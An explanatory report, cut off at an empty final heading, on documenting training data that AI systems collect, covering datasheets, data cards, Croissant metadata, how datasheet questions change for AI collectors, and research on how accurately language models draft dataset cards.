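# Machine-generated datasheets and data cards for training data collected by AI systems

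## Dataset documentation and AI systems that collect their own data

A machine learning model learns to reproduce patterns in its training data, such as text, images or code. The makers of a dataset decide what to include, what to leave out and how to clean the rest, but few of those decisions are visible in the finished files. Dataset documentation records them. Its standard forms, the datasheet and the data card, were designed when people made these decisions and could explain them afterwards. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. They search for datasets, assemble new ones from public records and write training examples, and they can also draft the documentation.

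### Datasheets, data cards and Croissant records

A datasheet is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer a fixed set of questions about it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated the proposal as *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021. The name comes from electronics, where each component ships with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The group first tried its questions on two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews, and then with product teams at two large US technology companies, revising as gaps appeared. After feedback from lawyers, the group replaced questions that asked outright about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that nobody filling in a datasheet would have to make a legal judgment. The questions fall into seven parts, shown here with one shortened example from each.

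| Part | Sample question | Other matters in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and on whose behalf? | Purpose, funding |
| Composition | How many instances does it contain? | Labels, errors, confidential or sensitive material |
| Collection process | What was the sampling strategy? | Tools, dates, consent, ethical review |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Steps taken, availability of the software |
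| Uses | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | Past uses, possible harms |
| Distribution | Under what licence will others receive it? | Channels, third-party restrictions, export controls |
| Maintenance | Who will host and support it? | Updates, errata, fate of older versions |

Datasheets mainly serve two groups. Dataset creators have to think through their assumptions to answer the questions, and potential users learn enough to judge whether the dataset fits their task. Gebru and colleagues gave the benefit to creators so much weight that they advised against automating the process, since creators would not have to reflect if the answers were filled in for them. Machine-generated datasheets go against this advice, so the case for them depends on how well they inform readers.

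A data card is a shorter, structured summary for the people who will use or review a dataset. Google had already published one with its Open Images collection when Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, turned the form into a general method. Over 24 months they worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on 22 cards, and distilled the recurring questions into a template of 31 themes. Their intended readers include reviewers who may never touch the data themselves. (They call these readers "agents", by which they mean people with the power to decide how a dataset is used, and not AI agents.)

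Two findings by Pushkarna and colleagues bear directly on machine authorship. They found that the most valuable content of a card is what a reader cannot infer from the data, such as the rationale for a choice or the intended use. Readers also told them that known gaps mattered as much as known facts, and that they wanted to see whether a missing answer was secret, irrelevant or unknown.

Datasheets and data cards are written in prose, which software reads poorly. Croissant addresses this problem with a machine-readable format for dataset metadata. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, announced it in March 2024, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes the format, which has four layers and builds on schema.org, the vocabulary that search engines already use to index web pages. The paper's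 example is an image dataset named PASS. The metadata layer holds the dataset's name, licence and citation. The resource layer lists the files, each with a web address and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The structure layer joins each image to its row in an accompanying table, and the semantic layer marks two of the table's columns as geographic coordinates so that a program can load them correctly.

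An extension for responsible AI adds fields on topics such as collection, labelling and fairness, drawn largely from datasheets and data cards. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 10 core fields and 20 responsible-AI fields in the current version. The division matters because hosting platforms can work out structural metadata from the files, but someone has to supply the context.

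Croissant is mainly for software that people use to search for, load and audit datasets. Google Research's *Croissant* announcement reported that three large repositories, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, supported it from the 1.0 release. The Open Data Institute now says that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have Croissant metadata. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, required the responsible-AI file for dataset submissions in 2026.

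In version 1.1 of the Croissant format, provenance entries link a dataset, a file or a single record to its sources and processing steps, and can name either people or software as responsible (MLCommons, 2026). The *Croissant Format Specification* also lists AI agents among the expected readers, checking a dataset against responsible-AI criteria before they use it. Provenance entries can therefore identify an AI collector, but the format does not ensure that what the collector enters is true.

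### Four degrees of autonomous collection

The collector is the AI system that finds, selects or builds training data, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes data acquisition as the stage at which a model gathers or produces data to improve itself, inside a loop that needs no continuous human supervision. The loop can include outside helpers such as teacher models and automatic graders, so long as it runs by itself. In many current systems, the data is the collector's "own" in an even looser sense, because a different, often smaller model trains on it.

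Yang and colleagues sort data acquisition into three tiers: curating existing data, interacting with tools and environments, and generating data. For documentation, a slightly different scale is more useful, based on how much of the data already existed and had been described by someone else before collection began. Its four degrees are selecting from a fixed pool, finding existing datasets on the web, building new datasets from public records, and generating examples.

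An AI system that collects data has the least freedom when it selects from a fixed pool. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Curation-Bench, in which coding agents choose 10,000 training examples from about 665,000. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with mathematics and code, in which the candidate data, model and training recipe were fixed and the agents controlled only the selection strategy. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, a model trained on the agents' selection solved 47% at least once in 32 attempts, against 33% for a model trained on a random subset. Gains of that size give operators a reason to delegate selection to agents. This kind of collection is also fairly easy to document, because anyone who has the pool can compare it with the selection and see exactly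 what the agent left out.

That subtraction is no longer possible when the collector searches the open web for existing datasets. *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticDS, a system that takes a plain-language request and returns a ranked list of datasets from Hugging Face. One language model component plans the search, ordinary code executes it, and another model component reviews the evidence for each candidate. The agent in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) searches the same site, reads the dataset cards, and picks datasets or parts of them. It then goes further than AgenticDS by training a model, testing it, and revising its selection principles for the next round.

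AI systems that collect their own data read other people's dataset cards before writing their own documentation, so missing information in those cards limits the information available to them. AgenticDS treats a missing field as unknown and keeps the dataset as a candidate. That is sensible for search, but it means that a dataset whose card gives no licence can remain a candidate even when the request specifies one. A datasheet for the resulting collection would have to record that uncertainty.

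How well such searches work is changing quickly. In *DatasetResearch*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 208 requests modelled on real datasets and asked AI systems to meet them by searching for data or generating it. The best system scored 22% on the 20 hardest requests, but that result is from August 2025 and the models are now several generations old. They also noted that, in earlier research, language models asked to recommend datasets sometimes named ones that did not exist, a hazard more relevant to documentation.

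When an AI system builds a new dataset from public records, no earlier curator's description covers the whole dataset. *AutoData* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, in which eight agents turn a one-sentence request into a dataset. Some agents browse websites and write a plan, and others turn the plan into a program, run it and test the output. By November 2026 the practice had moved beyond demonstration. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports on a service that published 14 datasets in under four days without a person approving each one.

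Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?* why collecting data is harder than retrieval, in which a model looks things up in a prepared store. An AI system that collects data has to navigate unfamiliar sites, handle sources that change or close, and clean raw material of uneven quality. Each step involves choices that a user of the dataset might want to know about.

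In the most extreme case, the collector writes the examples itself. In *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project unrelated to the similarly named AutoData, an agent wrote research questions from computer science papers. A weak model and a strong model then attempted each question. The agent kept a question only if the strong model did well and the weak one did clearly worse. Otherwise, it tried again from another angle.

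Agents are still inefficient at generating more demanding data. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on writing executable tasks for training another agent, and none scored above 20 out of 100 within 45 minutes per task. Most of the failures were tasks that the target model solved either too often or never. One of the five agents was the target model itself. It hit the right difficulty more often than the others but had the lowest score, because many of its tasks were near-copies of the originals. A description that presented those tasks as new would have been wrong, and a reader could not have detected the error without the originals.

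Real systems also mix the degrees. The agent in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) looks for public datasets and, when a task has none, uses a teacher model to write seed examples and then expands them. A single label for the whole dataset would hide where each item came from.

### The data, the run log and the collector's account

A collection run can leave three kinds of record. The data is the training set, ideally with a manifest that lists every item with its source and a hash of its content. The run log records the collector's searches, downloads and commands, with their times. The harness, the ordinary software that executes the collector's tool calls, writes this log. The account is everything the collector writes about its own work, from brief notes during the run to a finished datasheet. Curation-Bench keeps all three, storing manifests and test results with the agent's notes on each attempt.

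Meta's Autodata illustrates how a finished dataset, a log of the run and the agent's own account can each contain information the others lack. The agent worked through more than 10,000 papers and accepted about 2,800 questions, of which 1,300 remained after a final quality check. Anyone with those 1,300 questions can count them and measure their length or difficulty. From a log of the run, but not from the finished set alone, they could also learn that the agent needed an average of 6.6 rounds for each question it accepted and that most rejected drafts had proved too easy. If the agent's reasons for choosing one new angle over another are recorded anywhere, they would be in its own account.

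Logs can also miss things. The agent in *Pioneer Agent* has unrestricted access to a command line, and a harness that recorded only commands would log a script that fetched thousands of pages as a single entry. The operator decides how detailed the log is and who may see it. Still, a log entry is made when the action happens, whether or not the collector thinks the action was wise.

Of the three records, only the account is written by the model it describes. The model that judged a source suitable also describes that source, so if it misread a licence or misunderstood a population when it chose the data, the mistake is likely to reappear in the document with a plausible explanation, even without any intent to mislead. Chen and colleagues observe this problem at the search stage. When an agent uses tools freely, the model that picks a dataset also declares it a match, with no separate check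 that the request's conditions hold. Their remedy was to put deterministic code between the model's decisions. Ding and colleagues made a similar separation in their experiments. A model assesses what each trial showed, but the harness determines whether the strategy ran as planned and whether it beat the earlier best, and the system stores the two verdicts separately.

Datasheets written by people are also self-reports, and machines may do better in some respects. People often write documentation late and from memory, after the colleague who knew the answer has moved on. Pushkarna and colleagues wanted cards to grow alongside the dataset, with each field handled by whoever knew most about it, and a collector that documents data as it gathers it could come closer to that ideal than many teams do. Automation could also help with volume, since users added more than 32,000 datasets a month to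 Hugging Face in 2025, according to figures cited by Arda and colleagues, far more than anyone could document carefully by hand. But a human curator can answer follow-up questions from experience and bears some responsibility for the answers. A collector questioned after the run may have no access to the information it had at the time and can still produce a fluent explanation, while responsibility stays with the operator, who may not have watched any of the collection.

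An auditor who receives a collector's datasheet therefore has to determine whether to trust the account and which parts of it the audit needs.

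## Which datasheet questions change when no human curated the data

Most datasheet questions are still worth answering when an AI system curated the data, but the answers have to come from different sources.

Software copies logged fields, such as search queries and retrieval dates, from the run log. It computes measured fields, such as the number of documents and the mix of languages, from the data. Judged fields, such as known biases and unsuitable uses, need interpretation, so the collector, another model or a person has to write them. Only the operator has a few other answers, such as who paid for the run and who will deal with complaints.

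Gebru and colleagues advised dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data and to answer them once collection was complete. Reading them first matters even more when the collector is an AI system. A person who forgot to write down a date can often work it out from old emails, but if the harness never recorded which pages the AI system opened, the list may be impossible to recover. The operator therefore has to read the questions before the run and decide what the harness should record.

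### The seven parts, question by question

The motivation part begins with "For what purpose was the dataset created?" A collector starts from instructions, so the harness can store the purpose word for word and nobody has to reconstruct it later. But the collector may have narrowed that purpose. For example, an operator might ask for medical conversations, and the collector might gather only English-language health forums because they were easy to reach. Readers need both the original request and the collector's interpretation of it.

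The question "Who created the dataset" needs the most rewording. Gebru and colleagues expected the answer to name a team or research group and the company or institution behind it. For an AI collector, the useful details are the model version, its instructions, its permissions and any human approval. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a web form for dataset submissions, already covers some of these. Authors use it to describe each activity that produced the data and who or what performed it. If a language model performed the activity, they should give its name, version and prompting strategy.

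In the Croissant format, an AI collector can appear in the provenance entries but not in the required creator field, which MLCommons reserves for people and organisations. The creator field therefore names a responsible party, but someone who reads only that field will not learn that a model chose the data.

An AI collector's permissions can explain a great deal about its dataset. For example, a collector without a login for a paid archive will build the dataset from free sources. Gebru and colleagues had no question about permissions, which would rarely have explained much about a research group's data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an AI agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. For a collector, these would cover which sites and accounts it could use, whether it could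 guess personal attributes such as age, which tools it could run, and whether it could add items to the training set without approval.

The approval entry should name the person who gave approval and state what they reviewed, since approving a search plan is different from approving the finished data. Kang and colleagues recommend treating agent-curated datasets as candidates until a person or a program has reviewed them for representation, safety and licence compliance, so the datasheet should distinguish human review from automated review. "Nobody" is also a legitimate answer, and would be the correct one for the service that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe, which published datasets without a person approving each one.

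Most composition questions need no rewording, because software can count instances, missing values and labels at least as well as a person can. The exception is the question of whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative. If the collector selects from a fixed pool, the pool is the larger set, but if it searches the web, nobody can define the larger set. The answer should then list the queries and the results that the collector examined. Filling in the field on whether those results are representative of anything larger requires judgment.

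The composition section also needs a question about which items a model wrote. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) argues that existing datasheet categories fall short now that language models often generate data as well as learn from it. The paper also argues that most checklists and datasheets make it hard to spot labels that people and models produced together. The NeurIPS form has a yes/no field for synthetic content, but NeurIPS warns that it is of limited use unless authors also identify the seed data and the generator and describe how they validated the output.

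The collection question about who gathered the data and "how were they compensated" mostly stops applying when an AI system does the collecting. Gebru and colleagues had students, crowdworkers and contractors in mind. Readers will lose little, because few creators ever answered it. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. Only eight pages had information about the people who collected the data and their pay. The question still applies if the AI system hired crowdworkers or reused a dataset that people labelled. For a reused dataset, the datasheet should point to the source's own documentation or state that the pay is unknown. It would also help to record the time and spending limits for the run, since the system leaves sources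 unvisited if it reaches either limit.

The question "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" is easier for a machine to answer than for a person. Rondina and colleagues found an answer for 19 of their 100 datasets, and Arda and colleagues found one in fewer than a quarter of 602 dataset papers, but a harness can timestamp every retrieval. Gebru and colleagues also asked whether the timeframe matched when the material was created, and gave a recent crawl of old news articles as an example of a mismatch. Retrieval times don't show when the material was created, so those dates have to come from the items themselves, and many web pages have none.

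Questions about consent and ethical review need a named operator to answer them. One of them reads "Did you collect the data from the individuals in question directly", and "you" cannot sensibly refer to a model. An AI collector can find a website's terms of use, but it usually cannot learn whether the people who wrote the posts agreed to have a model trained on them. It also cannot take responsibility for an ethical review or for honouring a request to withdraw. If it writes that the data required no ethical review, an accountable person may never have considered the question. The operator should name the person or board that reviewed the collection, or state that nobody did.

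Other templates already assign these matters to organisations. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides documentation templates for complying with the EU's AI Act. They include fields for responsible roles and for data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation analyses the risks to the people whose data it uses. Human curators have documented these matters poorly. In Rondina and colleagues' sample of 100 dataset pages, one mentioned ethical review, none included an analysis of the impact on the people in the data, and two of the 38 for datasets about people had information on consent.

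The preprocessing questions include whether the creators kept the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available. A well-designed harness can record the answers to both. Kang and colleagues store each round's curation script under a commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the files. A stored script is less helpful if the collector cleaned the data by reading and rewriting it instead of running code. The operator would then have to keep the model version, the instructions and copies of the text from before and after cleaning.

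"Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" is the hardest question in the uses part, and it doesn't change when no human curated the data. Rondina and colleagues found an answer for only two of the 100 popular datasets they studied. A language model will readily supply one, so the risk is now a generic warning rather than a missing answer. NeurIPS asks authors to describe the actual distribution, for example which countries most annotators came from, instead of writing that a dataset may contain demographic bias. It also asks them to list tasks for which they have no evidence that the dataset is valid, even if those tasks look like natural extensions.

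Gebru and colleagues wrote the distribution questions with a single licence in mind, but a dataset collected by an AI system may carry hundreds. The harness can record the licence attached to each source, but deciding whether the licences are compatible takes legal judgment. NeurIPS notes that a non-commercial restriction on one source carries over to anything derived from it. The conference's form has slots for only five source datasets, and a collector could exceed that within minutes, so a full answer needs a manifest.

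The operator is also a better answer than the model to the maintenance question "Who will be supporting/hosting/maintaining the dataset?", because a provider can withdraw a model version. Gebru and colleagues conceded that their questions could cause problems for datasets that change often, as a dataset normally does when a collector keeps updating it. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating each version of the document as fixed, so that readers can reconstruct what it contained at the time.

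### Sorting the questions by source

The table shows these changes for 13 questions, some of which are shortened. "Operator" marks answers that can't be obtained from the run log or the data.

| Original question | Version for a collector | Kind of field | Proper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did someone create the dataset? | What did the operator request, and how did the collector interpret it? | Logged, then judged | Stored instructions; the collector's plan |
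| Who created it? | Which model version, with which instructions and permissions? | Logged | Harness settings |
| On whose behalf? | Which operator is responsible, and who approved what? | Operator | Signed statement |
| How many instances does it contain? | Unchanged | Measured | Final files |
| Is it a sample of a larger set? | Which pool or search results did the collector draw on? | Logged; representativeness judged | Run log; reviewer's assessment |
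| Does it contain confidential material? | Unchanged | Judged | Automated scan, then human review |
| Who collected the data, and for what pay? | Did people take part, and what limits did the run have? | Operator; limits logged | Payment records; harness settings |
| Over what timeframe? | When did the harness retrieve each item, and how old is the item? | Logged; age measured | Retrieval times; dates in the items |
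| Did anyone conduct an ethical review? | Which person or board, and with what result? | Operator | Review record, or "none" |
| Did the people in the data consent? | What evidence of consent does the operator hold? | Operator | Consent records, or "none" |
| Did the creators keep the raw data? | Unchanged | Logged | Archived copies with hashes |
| For which tasks is it unsuitable? | Unchanged | Judged | Reviewer's assessment, tied to measurements |
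| Under what licence will others receive it? | What licence does each source have, and are they compatible? | Logged; compatibility judged | Manifest; legal review |

Some entries that look factual require judgment, so an operator who wants software to fill in a field has to define it first. Arda and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each metadata entry that a language model had extracted from 102 dataset papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators scored 0.96 on whether a dataset was live, meaning that its contents kept changing, but only 0.46 on the preprocessing description, which takes interpretation. The score for the publisher's name was slightly below zero because the annotators disagreed about whether "publisher" meant the website hosting the data, the venue that published the paper or the authors' institution.

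### Whether automation defeats the purpose

"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) states that "the process of creating a datasheet is not intended to be automated", because the process is meant to make dataset creators reflect. This supports a more basic objection: a machine-generated datasheet could be accurate in every entry and still fail to prompt that reflection. For example, someone who has to explain where personal data came from may decide to remove it. If the AI system that collected the data writes the explanation after the run, the question may never reach a person who could make that decision.

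*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major et al., 2021) describes a similar aim for Hugging Face's card templates, which use free-text fields to encourage reflection on how people develop and might use a dataset.

One could reply that most creators did not do this reflecting, or left no record of it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a dataset card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up just 2.1%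 of the text.

The platform has grown more than twentyfold since then. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, retrieved metadata for 554,300 Hugging Face datasets in December 2025. They report lower coverage for attributes such as language and task, which mostly depend on what people declare when they upload a dataset. This suggests that people still leave gaps where the platform cannot fill in the answer for them. The result is not directly comparable with the 2023 count, because a card can mention a language in its text without a tag for it.

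Research papers are more informative. Arda and colleagues found that dataset papers covered 64.0% of the 30 Croissant fields on average, though for most of the papers a language model extracted the information and no person checked it. In the 102 papers that people checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI entries had no answer, about three times the rate for core fields such as name and licence.

These figures show that human documentation is a weak standard, but they overstate the problem for most users, because datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads in Yang, Liang and Zou's count. An empty card is also no evidence that reflection is useless when people do it.

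Writing a datasheet can make people think, but it does not do so reliably, and the evidence is limited. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 51 publications and found that about half, including the original datasheet proposal, had only demonstrated that a method was feasible. In one study it describes of people reading documentation, practitioners who had a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to produce a concrete plan of action. Among people writing documentation, the review cites teams for whom the process prompted a discussion of how to label gender in a dataset, but it also reports that practitioners in a hurry copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions unanswered.

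Automation can also make gaps harder to see. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first looks for answers in a dataset's paper and repository page, then fills any remaining blank fields with entries based on the cards of similar datasets. This may work for file format, but for consent or ethical review it could produce a plausible entry that describes some other dataset's history, which would be less informative than a blank.

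The reply is therefore convincing for logged and measured fields, since creators rarely learn much from typing in a retrieval date and often leave it out. It is not convincing for judged fields or the operator's own answers. Gaps there in human-written cards suggest that nobody thought the question through, and generated text would only hide that. Winecoff and Bogen report a similar division among practitioners, who want to automate as much as possible but accept that in some cases parts of the work must stay manual. They single out the rationale for design decisions as hard to automate, and warn that manual sections can become outdated as the system changes.

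Operators could preserve much of the reflection that datasheets are meant to prompt by answering a few questions before the run: why they want the data, which uses they rule out, what entitles them to use personal information, and who will approve the result. The harness could block the run until they answer. Such design choices affect what people write. Rondina and colleagues found links to papers or systems using the data on 92% of the Hugging Face pages and on none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages, and they attribute the difference to what each platform's metadata structure includes. But a required field does not guarantee a thoughtful answer. Winata and colleagues warn that metadata checks at conferences may become formalities, because authors can give vague answers and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret them.

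## How accurately language models draft dataset cards

In most research on machine-written dataset cards, a person has already described the dataset in a paper or on a repository page, and a language model has to move the information into the right fields. This is easier than the task a collector faces, because a collector that has just built a dataset has no such description to read. The results are therefore close to a best case for fields that need explanation. Some of the evidence also comes from model cards, which describe trained AI models instead of datasets.

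### The usual pipeline

The standard method has four steps. Software first converts the paper and the repository pages to plain text and splits them into passages. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlapped by a tenth, and each boundary fell at the end of a sentence so that no statement was cut off.

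The next step is to match passages to fields. A common approach converts each passage and each field's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages closest to the question. This worked poorly in MetaGAI, where two models that rank text by similarity made the right first match less than 14% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a language model that read each passage and identified which fields it could inform. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method, used in an early system called CardGen. A model predicted which sections of a paper would contain the answer and wrote a hypothetical answer, and the software then searched those sections for similar passages.

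A language model then drafts each field from that field's passages, under instructions to use nothing else. In MetaGAI, three small models each drafted every field independently and attached a verbatim quotation and a confidence level.

The last step checks the draft against the source. Zhang and colleagues used a larger model to compare the three drafts with the source passages, remove claims about other people's datasets and merge what remained. A simpler check uses ordinary code to confirm that the supporting quotation appears in the paper.

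A quotation check can miss wrong answers, as an early experiment shows. In *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024) ran a pipeline of this type on 12 papers describing scientific datasets. GPT-3.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, but it got the licence right for only one of the 12 datasets, and for five of them its answer was unfaithful to the paper. The papers contained little about the dataset's licence but did include licence terms for the journal article, and the model confused the two. It also mistook publication dates for collection dates and the authors' universities for the places where the data came from. Nearly all of these wrong answers corresponded to something in the paper, so a quotation check would have accepted them.

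### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how well the source supports a card's claims. Zhang and colleagues score it from 1, for major unsupported claims, to 5, for full support. They score accuracy separately because a card that repeats a mistake in the source paper is faithful but inaccurate.

Completeness measures how many of the expected fields the card fills. Zhang and colleagues compare the draft with a reference card:

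completeness = |K(draft) ∩ K(reference)| ÷ |K(reference)|

Here K(card) is the set of fields that contain any text, ∩ selects the fields filled in both cards, and the vertical bars count fields. Suppose the reference card has 20 filled fields, and the draft has 15 of those filled plus two others. The draft's completeness is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The two extra fields don't affect the score, even if their contents are invented, and a wrong answer in any of the 20 fields gets full credit. Neither completeness nor faithfulness is very informative alone, because a system could get a perfect completeness score by writing something in every field, or a perfect faithfulness score by writing a single well-supported sentence.

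### One pass over the whole paper

The most detailed test is CroissantMiner, by Arda and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the Croissant fields for 602 dataset papers. For 102 of those papers, 22 volunteers compared the entries with the paper's text, giving 9,595 ratings of 3,060 entries. They judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of ratings and partly or wholly incorrect in the rest.

The 83.4% includes fields that the model correctly left blank. In those 102 papers, 27.7% of the fields had no documented value. Even if the model had left all of these blank, roughly 77% of the remaining fields would have been rated correct, so this is an approximate lower limit.

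Among the ratings that flagged an error, 43.0% were for incomplete entries, 19.5% for information in the wrong field and 9.7% for hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the paper. Hallucinations made up about 1.6% of all ratings. That rate is low, but the model was given the paper and explicitly instructed to return nothing when the paper did not contain the answer.

Arda and colleagues then used 88 of the 102 papers to score 24 systems from 0 to 1. Ordinary code scored the core fields and a language model judged the responsible-AI fields, with half credit for partly correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.709, when it read the whole paper and filled in every field in a single call. It scored lower in all four multi-step designs.

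| Design | How it works | Score with Sonnet 4.6 | Documented responsible-AI fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | One call reads the whole paper and fills all 30 fields | 0.709 | 2.4% |
| ReAct agent | The model chooses fields and tools turn by turn | 0.652 | 13.4% |
| Parallel specialists | Five calls read the whole paper, each for its own group of fields | 0.647 | 10.9% |
| Triage and critique | The system predicts what the paper documents, extracts values with quotations, retries likely gaps and removes unsupported text | 0.624 | 14.8% |
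| Locator-extractor | The system selects passages for each group of fields and extracts from those alone | 0.566 | 12.9% |

The locator-extractor, the closest of the four designs to the usual pipeline, ranked last. It was also the only one whose extraction calls didn't include the whole paper, so it couldn't extract facts outside the selected passages. Zhang and colleagues split their documents because models can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the whole paper fits within that limit, selecting passages seems to hurt accuracy more than it helps.

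That doesn't explain why the three designs that did read the whole paper also did worse. Arda and colleagues examined 117 cases in which a multi-step system had done worse than the single pass, and found that when the work was divided, facts often ended up outside the fields they belonged in. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, one specialist left the field on annotators blank while others recorded, under different headings, that graduate and undergraduate students had collected the questions. In eight of the 15 blanks sampled from the ReAct agent, the agent had put the missing fact in another field or in its explanation for leaving the field empty. A single call fills in all the fields together, so it can put each fact where it belongs.

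The single pass also scored highest with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though with Gemini it led the best multi-step design by only 0.008. On the same model, the multi-step designs cost 1.2 to 7.8 times as much as the single pass, which cost about 13 cents a paper with Sonnet 4.6. The result covers four designs, and a better one may exist, but operators shouldn't assume that more agents will produce a more accurate card.

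### Values for fields nobody documented

Scores differ more between fields than between most of the systems. The table gives the winning system's scores on the 88 test papers.

| Field | Papers that document it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 88 | 0.98 |
| Source data | 88 | 0.96 |
| Collection method | 88 | 0.94 |
| Limitations | 85 | 0.87 |
| Preprocessing | 84 | 0.79 |
| Collection period | 24 | 0.74 |
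| Known biases | 68 | 0.66 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 26 | 0.53 |
| Licence | 22 | 0.42 |
| Handling of missing data | 11 | 0.25 |

The scoring rules partly explain the lowest scores in the table. A field left blank by both the system and the reference isn't counted, but a value supplied where the paper has none scores zero. A low score for a rarely documented field can therefore reflect invented values as well as errors in documented ones. The scores don't separate the two, and they are unstable for fields with few documented cases. Still, Arda and colleagues report a systematic tendency to fill undocumented fields. They warn that for biases, social impact and sensitive information, a model's interpretation can misrepresent what the dataset's creators claimed.

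Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on papers with sparser documentation, averaging 0.789 on the best-documented quarter and 0.694 on the most sparsely documented quarter. The number of pages made no measurable difference.

Models tend to fill such gaps with generic text. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to rearrange 48 existing model cards under standard headings without adding anything. They checked the results by hand and found additions or misreadings in 10.2% of the sections. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations were the worst, each with problems in 15 of the 48 cards. For intended users, the model often supplied a broad list of researchers, developers and businesses, regardless of the original text. In 10 cards, the ethics section included the template's description of what belonged there.

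Agreement between models does not show that their drafts are accurate. The three drafting models in MetaGAI gave especially similar answers on ethical considerations, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models producing similar placeholder text when they had no evidence to report. An operator who treated agreement as confirmation would therefore be most confident about a field for which there was no information.

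### Faithful cards with missing fields

MetaGAI is larger than CroissantMiner, with 2,541 entries that each combine a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. Zhang and colleagues had ten models write cards from the papers alone, and three other language models judged the quality of the cards for 500 entries. All ten models received lower marks for data cards than for model cards, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale. Data cards cover privacy, security and maintenance plans, but researchers often treat the dataset as a side matter in their papers and write little about these topics. The six open-weight models also filled a smaller share of the expected fields in data cards than in model cards, while the four commercial ones filled a larger share.

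The most faithful model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 4.33 for faithfulness on data cards but left out about 30% of the fields that the reference cards filled. It was also the most complete of the ten models, so the comparison between models doesn't show the trade-off between faithfulness and completeness that Zhang and colleagues describe. The model may have had an advantage because it had selected the source passages for the reference cards.

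CroissantMiner offers better evidence of a trade-off because it changes the instructions while keeping the model the same. In the triage-and-critique design, Sonnet 4.6 was told to fill a field only if the dataset's paper discussed it explicitly, and the system deleted long answers whose supporting quotation it could not find. It left 14.8% of the documented responsible-AI fields blank, about six times the rate for a single pass. Its overall score was also lower, even though the scoring penalises an invented value as heavily as a missing one. For an auditor, however, an invented value is more serious, because the auditor would look into a blank licence field but might accept a wrong licence without checking.

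The same tradeoff is more extreme in cards written by people. Liu and colleagues had human raters compare 50 model cards from people and seven language models, and found that the human-written cards were the least complete but slightly the most accurate. The scores appear to be average rankings from 1 to 8, with 8 the best. Claude 3 Opus scored 7.28 for completeness and 6.56 for accuracy, while people scored 1.92 and 6.66. The models tested are from 2024 and earlier, so the accuracy gap may have closed since.

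More source material did not help much in MetaGAI. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the GitHub and Hugging Face pages as well as the paper for 100 cards. One human rater's average score rose by 0.018 points and the other's fell by 0.021, while the three model judges disagreed on whether scores rose or fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to find scattered facts in long inputs. That is plausible, but the test measured the quality of the text, not the number of fields filled. The extra pages may still have filled in missing fields on some cards, particularly as 27% to 31% of the data-card fields in the reference set drew on more than one source.

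### Cards written from repository files

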